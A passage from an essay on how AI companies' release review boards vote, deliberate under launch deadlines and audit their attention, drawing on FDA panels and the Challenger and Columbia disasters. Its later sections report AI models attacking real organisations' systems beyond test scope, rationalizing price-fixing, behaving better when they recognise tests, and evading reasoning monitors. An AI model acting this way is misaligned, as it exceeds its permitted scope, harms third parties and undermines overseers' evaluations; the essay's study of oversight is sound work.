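After the count, each member would write down the reason for their vote, and the company would send the reasons to the chief executive along with the result. Members should not be able to attach conditions to a yes vote. If several of them would support a release only with an extra safeguard, the board should vote separately on a release with that safeguard.

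Recording reasons after the vote means that a member may reveal an important fact too late to affect anyone's decision. If that happens, the chair could reopen the discussion and hold a second sealed vote. The company should keep both counts, so that a chair can't keep calling votes until the board gives the desired answer and then report only the last count.

Even with sealed ballots, the first person to speak may have more influence than the last. Rotating the speaking order would keep the same person from having that advantage on every issue. A board with three issues to discuss could start with a different member each time, or draw names at random. The chair and other senior people would stay out of the rotation, since they should speak last.

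Finally, the board could vote on each risk separately, as FDA panels often vote separately on safety and effectiveness. This would make every member take a position on hidden misalignment as well as on dangers that have a test score. The ballot should include "not enough evidence to judge", since some members will be unable to say more. The secretary should also collect the votes on all the risks before announcing any of them. FDA panelists learn the result of one question before they vote on the next, which could influence their later votes.

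But a board can get a misleading answer if it simply adds up the separate votes. Suppose three members each think a model is too dangerous to release, but for different reasons.

| Member | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Hidden misalignment | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | No |
| Security engineer | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | No |
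| Alignment researcher | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | No |
| Result | Acceptable, 2–1 | Acceptable, 2–1 | Acceptable, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

A majority of a board can find each risk acceptable even when no member wants to release the model. If the company asks only about the individual risks, it will conclude that the board has cleared the release, but if it asks only about the release, it won't learn which safeguards to improve. The board should therefore vote on both, and the company should decide beforehand what happens if the two results conflict.

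In this example, each objection also comes from the member who knows most about the risk it raises. The company could require the chief executive to answer any such objection in writing before a release, even when the specialist is outvoted.

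## Deciding under a launch date

Someone has to decide when a board has deliberated enough to vote. If the company has already announced a launch date, the board may have to vote by then regardless of what it has learned. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modeled how FDA panels choose when to stop deliberating and estimated what they would lose by stopping sooner.

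### How a panel decides to stop

In the model, a drug is either good, meaning safe and effective, or bad. Panel members start with a rough probability that it is good. They question the company and the FDA's staff, and revise the probability after each answer. How sure a member must be before approving the drug depends on how much worse that member thinks it is to approve a bad drug than to reject a good one.

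The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and 2.94 at 95%. Each answer adds

((μ₁ − μ₀)/ρ²) × (*s* − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

where *s* is how favorable the answer was, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average answers for good and bad drugs, and ρ is the standard deviation of the answers. An answer halfway between the two averages changes nothing. Because answers vary a lot, a single one rarely settles much. At the rate Canen and Iaryczower estimated for the FDA's cancer drug panel, members who began at 50% would need an average of about 14 blocks of testimony, each 300 terms long, to become 95% sure of a good drug. At the rate for the medical device panels, they would need about 36.

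After each answer, the panel can ask another question or vote. It rejects the drug if the probability is low enough and approves it if the probability is high enough. Otherwise, it keeps asking questions until time runs out, then votes based on what it believes at that point. Each question takes time, and a member may also worry that the answers will lead colleagues to a decision the member opposes.

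Requiring more members to agree before the discussion ends makes the panel continue over a wider range of confidence levels. Suppose three members of a five-person board would stop and approve a release once they were 90% sure it was safe, a fourth at 95% and the fifth at 99%. If three members can end the discussion, it stops at 90%, but if all five must agree, it continues to 99%, which would take about 12 more blocks at the cancer panel's rate. The board still makes its final decision by simple majority, so the most cautious member can prolong the discussion but can't veto the release.

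### What FDA panels would lose by stopping sooner

Canen and Iaryczower applied the model to 803 questions from 361 meetings between 2007 and 2020. They trained a program to identify the phrases panelists used to justify yes and no votes, then used those phrases to score the presenters' statements. Of the 15 groups of panels they studied, 14 behaved as if every member had to agree before the discussion could end. The FDA has no such formal rule, but it tells chairs to hear any concern that could influence a vote before the panel votes.

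They then estimated how various changes would affect a panel's chance of making the correct recommendation.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Almost no deliberation | Usually a fall, of more than 10 percentage points in eight of the 15 groups |
| Half as much time | Usually a fall |
| Ending discussion by simple or two-thirds majority | Small, usually a fall |
| Replacing members with government scientists or experts from top research institutions | Often a small rise |

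Members had the written studies before they met, so the losses suggest that questioning people adds something to reading their reports. Answers to questions were also more informative than prepared presentations, and less favorable to approval. A board short of time should therefore cut presentations before questions.

None of the changes in rules or membership helped every panel. Relaxing the stopping rule made little difference because a panel's members usually had similar preferences about a given drug. Some panels also had problems that more discussion would not fix. The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven panels but below 50% for four. The antimicrobial drugs panel approved nearly all good drugs but seldom rejected bad ones, and the heart and kidney drugs panel did the reverse. Canen and Iaryczower attribute these poor results almost entirely to how members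 weighed approving a bad drug against rejecting a good one.

The direction of these estimates is more credible than their size. "Correct" here means correct according to the model, and the researchers did not check the recommendations against the drugs' later safety records. The model also assumes that members learn everything in public. It leaves out facts that only one member knows, which probably makes discussion look less valuable than it is. Leaving out confident members who talk colleagues out of sound doubts has the opposite effect.

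### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger at 9:38 the next morning. The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would stiffen in the cold and seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they held a teleconference with NASA that evening and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

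NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, although he said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that NASA might not be able to fly until April. The managers also had a technical argument, because gas had leaked past an O-ring even on a flight at 75°F. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back.

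Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president then said it was time for a management decision, and asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

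Earlier that evening, Thiokol had treated its uncertainty about the cold as a reason to wait, but by 11 p.m. it was treating it as a reason to go ahead. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready, and that he did not notice the reversal until days later.

The table shows why the reversal mattered. It assumes that whoever has the burden of proof must be at least 95% sure.

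| Probability that the launch is safe | Someone must show that it is safe | Someone must show that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Launch | Launch |
| 60% | Delay | Launch |
| 3% | Delay | Delay |

The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is inconclusive. A fixed launch date makes inconclusive evidence more likely because it leaves less time to resolve doubts.

It is less clear how much the launch date influenced the managers that night. Boisjoly thought they were under great pressure to launch, but the senior vice president, Jerald Mason, testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. An AI company's reviewers may face similar pressure if they know their employer wants to launch, even if no one mentions a date.

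After Thiokol changed its recommendation, a NASA manager asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center in charge of the boosters, knew Thiokol had raised a concern, but testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all its engineers opposed the flight. With a simultaneous vote like the FDA's, and the count sent to the senior officials, they would have known how many people opposed the launch.

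### Columbia and the request for pictures

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing during the ascent. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, and over the following days they made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of the managers did, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it.

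Those engineers then learned they had to show a "mandatory need". They didn't know what that meant, and they couldn't show how bad the damage was without the pictures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe.

The engineers presented their analysis to Ham's team on 24 January. Their software had predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted the prediction because the program usually overestimated damage. It was also designed for much smaller debris. The managers heard that the strike posed no danger to the flight and hardly discussed the assumptions behind that conclusion. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

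Columbia was already in orbit, but a finding that foam was dangerous could have delayed the next flight. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, which meant preparing and launching ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Five days into Columbia's flight, Ham reread the justification for flying after an earlier foam strike and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". CAIB inferred that she was already thinking about what the strike meant for later flights. Senior NASA managers denied that the date had put undue pressure on anyone. Employees said it had, and CAIB found that the evidence favored the employees.

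Ham had another reason for dropping the request. According to notes that CAIB obtained, she said NASA couldn't do anything about any damage the pictures showed. But Rodney Rocha, who co-led the damage assessment, had already suggested possible responses, including adjusting the temperature of the shuttle's structure and limiting its turns on the way down. The managers also had not established what the pictures would cost or how clear they would be. A review board makes the same mistake if it rejects a test as pointless before asking what it would do with a bad result.

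### Vaughan, Tufte and their critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers and engineers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal after seeing it over several years on flights that returned safely. She called this the normalization of deviance, and argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She later wrote most of a chapter of the Columbia report, which makes a similar argument about foam. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, published by NASA, Vaughan also thought that "structural secrecy", or poor communication between layers of the organization, made both problems worse.

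The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that foam had come off the same part of the shuttle's fuel tank on about 10% of all missions. NASA's managers had at first treated lost foam as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight, but by late 2002 they classed it as an accepted risk. An AI board could make the same mistake if it accepted an odd test result because the previous model had produced it too and nothing had gone wrong.

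Her account of Challenger is more open to dispute. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center that managed the boosters, summarises the presidential commission's harsher view that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Normalization also doesn't fully explain the evening before the launch, because Thiokol's engineers had not accepted the risk of a cold launch and their company at first supported them. It better explains why NASA's managers found the warning hard to believe than why Thiokol withdrew it.

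Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that plotting O-ring damage against temperature for every flight, including the undamaged ones, would have made the danger obvious. The commission had found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 0.5%.

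Boisjoly and several co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte used, and that his chart confused air temperature with O-ring temperature. So it's unfair to blame the engineers for not drawing that chart that night. But the criticism still applies to the review process as a whole, because NASA and Thiokol had had a year since the worst leak to collect the figures. On the eve of a launch, an analyst can usually only rearrange existing data.

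### What is known about AI launch dates

Few companies disclose how long reviewers have the evidence before a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of a forthcoming OpenAI model had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated testing had made its work more efficient. That may well be true of benchmarks, but it is less convincing for problems nobody has written a test for.

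According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cybersecurity threshold. It based this conclusion on a few days of preliminary internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and monitored all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after reaching that conclusion.

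In August, OpenAI acted on a danger it had not confirmed, which put the burden of proof where Thiokol's engineers had wanted it. The statement doesn't show who made the decision or whether OpenAI already had a September release in mind. Four weeks could have been enough time for new safeguards, or the time left before a planned launch.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can abandon a planned launch date. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. The news came out at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Ray reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. It is unclear whether Jain made the decision or what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended. OpenAI has not published the scores the model would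 have needed for release.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Jackson doubted that publicity was the only motive, because many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson objected mainly to a private company making the decision at all, since a competitor with the same test results might have launched. One shelved model is weak evidence about OpenAI's usual practice, because a company is unlikely to announce how often it launched on schedule despite its reviewers' doubts.

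Anthropic's delay came before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution, and it gave staff time to work before a finished model was waiting for a launch. He did not make the January start depend on a particular test result, so training could begin without the company having shown that the work succeeded.

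### Rules to set before the review

A company could protect the time for discussion by setting a minimum review period. The period should start when board members receive the complete reports, because late testing would otherwise use it up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but that rule doesn't cover release. A fixed minimum would waste time on trivial updates, so the board could waive it for an update if every member agreed. If staff substantially changed the model or its safeguards during the review, the period would restart.

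A company could also wait until the review is over to set a launch date, so that reviewers aren't the people who make it miss a date it has already promised to customers. But a large launch takes weeks to prepare, and a company can't leave its engineers and computers idle until the board finishes. NASA's schedules marked some flights "no earlier than" a given day. An AI company could do the same in its internal plans and announce a firm date only after the board had reported.

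The most important rule is a default for when a required test is unfinished or its result is ambiguous. The company should write it down before anyone sees the test results, because by launch week everyone will know which default favors the launch. The default could be to delay, or to release the model only to a small group of users whom staff can monitor closely.

Mulloy could fairly object that nobody can prove a launch completely safe, and that anyone with a vague doubt could then stop one indefinitely. So the default needs to specify which evidence is essential and how strong it must be. For example, a company might require a result on whether the model hides its abilities, but let a release go ahead without the fifth of five similar biology tests. The default would also have to bind the company's leaders, since at OpenAI the chief executive doesn't have to wait for the SAG.

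Companies also need rules for reopening a decision. After its customer objected, Thiokol reopened its recommendation against launching and reversed it without the agreement of the engineers who had made it. Mason described an argument that had not come across clearly earlier, about tests in which O-rings sealed even after technicians cut large pieces out of them. That might have been a good reason to look again, but Boisjoly testified that nobody asked him to contribute to the final charts. Before reversing a recommendation to delay, a company should require new evidence or a new argument in writing, and a written answer from the people who recommended the delay.

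A decision to launch should be easier to reopen. Any member could call the board back if a required test turned out to be faulty, a safeguard failed or the model behaved in a way the reports had not described. OpenAI has already committed to stating what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. It could also name the person who watches for each of those conditions and can stop the release. Before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers asked everyone to call if a problem arose, but the people who knew about the O-rings decided among themselves that they had resolved the problem.

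### What delay costs

A delay is worthwhile only if the company learns or fixes something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, that releasing an unsafe model would do 2,000 units of harm, and that each day of delay does one unit. A month of testing that would catch 60% of unsafe models prevents an average of 60 units of harm (0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000) and does 30. If the testing would catch only 20%, it prevents 20 units, and the company would do better to launch unless a different test or a narrower release could reduce the risk while doing less harm than the delay. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would weaken the case for delay.

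When a company shelves a model, it loses sales, and some customers leave for a competitor. The loss can be modest if most of the work is reusable. Jackson reported that OpenAI planned to keep building on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The shelving therefore seems to have set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models.

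Delaying a launch also hurts the public, because people go without a useful product or keep using an older one that may be less safe. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A board that recommends delay should also ask whether the model already in use needs new restrictions.

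One company's delay may do little to slow the technology as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This matters less for a release board, because delaying a launch can protect people from the model under review even if a competitor launches another the same week.

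## Whether AI release reviews over-attend to legible issues

No company is known to have recorded several release reviews and timed them, which would be the direct way to answer this question, so the public evidence is indirect. It consists of what companies write about each danger, how independent evaluators assess those accounts, and the problems discovered after a review had finished.

### Counting pages and tests

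The GPT-6 Astra System Card reports eight biology tests with preset threshold scores but no such tests for deception, which has no threshold in OpenAI's framework. By this count, the review focused heavily on a danger that OpenAI could measure.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report suggests the opposite. It covers three main dangers: misalignment, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment is probably the hardest of the three to measure, yet it takes up at least 67 of the 186 pages, or 36%. The table shows the approximate length of that chapter's main parts, based on their starting pages.

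| What Anthropic argues or describes | Pages |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | 9 |
| Known misalignment would do little harm | 3 |
| Models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown | 12 |
| Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts would do little harm | 2 |
| Safeguards would probably limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | 10 |
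| The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | 2 |
| Limitations | 2 |
| Appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models | At least 7 |

A page count can depend on how the person counting sorts the pages. The ten pages on safeguards also deal with context-dependent misalignment, and adding them to the two pages above gives it twelve, the same as pervasive misalignment. Without them, pervasive misalignment gets six times as much space.

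The share of pages given to an issue would be a poor measure of how long a board discusses it, even if everyone categorized the pages the same way. A test score and its threshold fit on one line of a table. Where no accepted test exists, a company has to argue its case at length, so a long chapter may be a sign of weak evidence. Members also read the documents before they meet, so they might have no questions about sixty clear pages but could spend an hour arguing about one odd number in a table.

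The public also reads a different version from the one reviewers see. The evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other companies' work.

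Documents are better evidence of which topics a review covered than of how much time it spent on them. Anthropic's staff evidently thought about context-dependent misalignment, because they listed among the limitations that some forms of it might be more harmful and harder to find than they expected. That doesn't show whether they discussed it in a meeting.

### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

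Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

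The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic wrote about misalignment at length and still couldn't rule it out, so the problem seems to have been a lack of evidence rather than neglect. METR's reasoning gives some support to reviewers who concentrate on what they can measure. Its agreement rested mostly on the models' limited abilities, and tests of what a model can do are better developed than tests of what it is inclined to do.

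However, that argument gets weaker as models improve. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A board that relies on models' limited abilities this year needs a better understanding of misalignment before that argument stops holding.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, but did neither. Its feedback on the draft led METR to make minor changes to the wording and method, but not to the conclusions.

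Anthropic has since given METR better access. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October reviewers had seen only the finished argument, but evaluators with this much access might be able to sit in on a release review.

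METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about a danger that does have a threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low for the models Anthropic had in July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold makes a question easy to state, but reviewers can still get the answer wrong, so the time a board spends on it isn't necessarily excessive.

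A company might also deal with some dangers outside its release reviews. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic company-wide assessments more promising than checks on single models at release. If a company examined misalignment thoroughly every few months, a release board could reasonably spend less time on it, provided members knew the latest findings and asked whether they still applied to the new model.

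### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It missed some relevant transcripts in that search and discovered the fourth incident in August.

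Another incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

Earlier reviews had partly considered such behavior. Anthropic attributes its own four incidents to biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, where it pursues a task even when this could cause harm. The company had described milder forms of both in system cards. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

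But Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. Readers of the system cards could have known about both tendencies and still not have guessed how far a model would take them.

A longer meeting might have led someone to propose such an exercise, but it could not have revealed the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's February Risk Report covered Opus 4.6, but the company did not find the incident until six months later. The evidence was in a transcript nobody had picked out. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far more than any board could read, so what a board sees depends partly on how well automated searches work.

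Those searches can miss the behavior that is hardest to measure. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning had led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place.

The incidents also don't fit the idea that reviewers spend too much time on simple issues at the expense of difficult ones. Whether a test environment has internet access is among the most legible safety questions, yet this dull technical check needed more time than it got. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

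Anthropic's first explanation is better evidence of a pull towards legible issues. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote to infer what Claude believed. A misconfigured network is much easier to explain and repair than a model that reasons its way into an attack. Anthropic attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the correction within six weeks.

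Newer models present reviewers with a similar problem. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A board could easily spend its time on whether 30% is low enough and neglect the harder question of whether that rate predicts what the models would do to a real target.

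XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the UK institute over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. It also found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

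Reviewers outside Anthropic had this problem too. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) described patterns in such incidents across the industry. If several companies failed to anticipate them, one board's habits are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Evidence that companies act on less legible dangers

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. By 31 August 2026, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had also strengthened its monitoring and set new requirements for outside partners that test its models without cyber safeguards.

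Companies also look beyond test scores. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra a High rating in biology as a precaution. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

These cases show that companies will sometimes make real sacrifices because of a danger that is hard to measure. They are weaker evidence about how boards divide their time. GPT-6.1 Astra had already scored poorly on alignment tests, so the concern was fairly legible, and the training slowdowns followed actual incidents. Stronger evidence would be a board delaying a model over a suspicion that no score or incident yet supported, but no such case is publicly known.

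### Other explanations for an imbalance

If a recording showed a board spending most of its time on dangers that have test scores, the reason might be that members are drawn to whatever is easy to discuss, but several other causes could also explain it. An observer could tell these causes apart only by looking at what else the board did.

| Possible cause | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
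| Preference for legible issues | Scored issues get more time than unscored ones even when members could settle something about both |
| Law | Risks that the law names get time even if nobody has a good test for them |
| Missing science | A danger gets more time once someone invents a test for it, though it is no greater than before |
| Commercial pressure | Members avoid questions that could delay the launch, including well-measured ones |
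| Sound judgement | Extra time on the neglected issues seldom changes a decision |

Harmful manipulation would be the easiest risk to use to check the legal explanation, because the EU lists it but OpenAI has no tiers of danger for it. If members discussed it at length for a European filing and barely mentioned it otherwise, the law would be the likely reason. Legal requirements can also leave gaps. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who complains that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on its internal use of models. Chief executive Dario Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

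Cotra, who works with METR, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether models do well on them only because they were trained to. A board that spends little time on these results may do so because it understands their limits.

Weak evidence can also mislead a board that does pay attention to it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies that describe misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. If a member brought one of these studies to a release review, the board might best use its time by asking what else could explain the result and then moving on.

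Commercial pressure is harder to detect from outside. In his case against Anthropic, Calvin cites $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that no longer commits the company to pause on its own. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. He said the biological safeguards were strong because trials had produced concerning results and the company had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

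That reply counts against the view that revenue always takes priority. It also suggests that evidence of a specific danger helps justify an expensive safeguard, which would give staff a good reason to concentrate on dangers they can demonstrate.

Several causes can operate at once. For example, a company in a hurry might fund few studies of deception, leaving its board with little to discuss. An observer would attribute the short discussion to a lack of research, even though commercial pressure caused that lack.

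The most favorable explanation is that the board deliberately left the neglected issue to someone who can make progress on it outside the meeting. An auditor could check this by asking who was assigned to investigate the issue and what they have found since the last review.

### How a company could audit its own reviews

A company could settle much of this by auditing its own meetings. The following design is untested, but it needs only a few people and ordinary methods for studying group discussion.

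After reading the reports but before seeing the agenda, each member privately divides 100 points among the issues according to how much harm a wrong decision on each could do. A few outsiders with access to the reports do the same. Everyone can add issues to the list. The auditor averages the points within each group and keeps the two sets of weights separate.

The outsiders are there because, when the reports contain no score for a danger, members may give it few points as well as little discussion. If members gave hidden misalignment 10 points and outsiders gave it 40, the auditor would know before anyone had spoken that the two groups disagreed about its importance. At least some of the outsiders should know about subjects the company finds hard to measure, or they will probably repeat the members' weights.

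During the meeting, an observer logs when each discussion starts and ends, who speaks, and each time someone contributes a new fact, proposes a new condition or changes position. Written comments and side conversations also count, because a board may have settled an issue by email and have little left to say about it.

Two coders who haven't seen the weights then assign each minute to an issue. They need a rule for remarks that belong to two issues, such as a suspicion that the model refused to help with a weapon only because it recognised the test. One workable rule is to assign a remark to the issue whose decision it could change, and to split the minute equally if it could change both decisions.

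The coders' raw agreement would overstate how reliable they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of minutes on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder assigns 50% of the minutes to one issue, 30% to another and 20% to a third. By chance they would agree on 38% of minutes (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.68, which researchers usually regard as substantial agreement. A much lower figure would mean that the coders needed clearer rules before anyone relied on the attention shares.

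For each issue, the auditor divides the attention share by the weight. A result of 1 means the issue's share of the time matched its share of the points. The auditor also marks which issues had a test score with a preset threshold, and compares the average ratio for those issues with the average for the rest.

One review can't show a pattern, because the model under review may have had an unusual problem. Suppose that scored issues came out ahead in all six of a company's reviews. If scored and unscored issues were equally likely to come out ahead, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (1 in 64). A result of five or more out of six would be much weaker evidence, because it would happen by chance 11% of the time. Even six out of six is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the same people attend every review and may repeat the same habit.

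The company could learn more from an experiment in which the chair tosses a coin before each review to decide whether scored or unscored issues come first. If unscored issues got much more time when they came first, agenda order would explain part of the imbalance. With only a few major releases a year, the company would need several years of results or help from other companies.

Recording meetings would raise the same worries about frankness and liability as keeping full minutes. The company could delete the recording once the coders finish and keep only the times and codes. Members may also behave better because someone is watching, and the audit would then understate the problem while helping to reduce it.

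The results would be worth publishing. Cotra argues that outside investigators should share the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers can form their own views and judge the investigators too. The same reasoning applies to review boards. If a company announced only that its board had divided its time well, readers would have to take its word. They could disagree if it published a table of weights and minutes, which need not reveal anything dangerous about the model.

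### When 10% of the weight takes half the time

Suppose an audit of a two-hour review produced the following figures, and that members and outsiders gave the same weights.

| Issue | Weight | Minutes | Attention share | Share ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | 10% | 60 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Cyber safeguards | 30% | 24 | 20% | 0.7 |
| Hidden misalignment | 60% | 36 | 30% | 0.5 |

The filters got five times their share of the board's time, and misalignment got half of its share. These figures could come from a board that used its time well or from one that wasted much of it on a legible issue, depending on what the board would have gained by moving time from one issue to the other.

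In this example, each percentage point of weight represents one unit of harm at stake. On the first board, an engineer has found that the filters miss some requests in certain languages, and members spend the last 20 minutes of the filter discussion working out which users to restrict. Those minutes have a 30% chance of preventing the harm at stake from filter failures. Staff have nothing new on misalignment, so 20 more minutes on it would have only a 1% chance of preventing the harm at stake there. On the second board, members spend the last 20 minutes of the filter discussion repeating their preferences while a tester waits to describe some odd transcripts.

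| Board | Chance for the last 20 minutes on filters | Chance for 20 more minutes on misalignment | Result of moving the 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 1% | Loses 2.4 units |
| Second | 1% | 10% | Gains 5.9 units |

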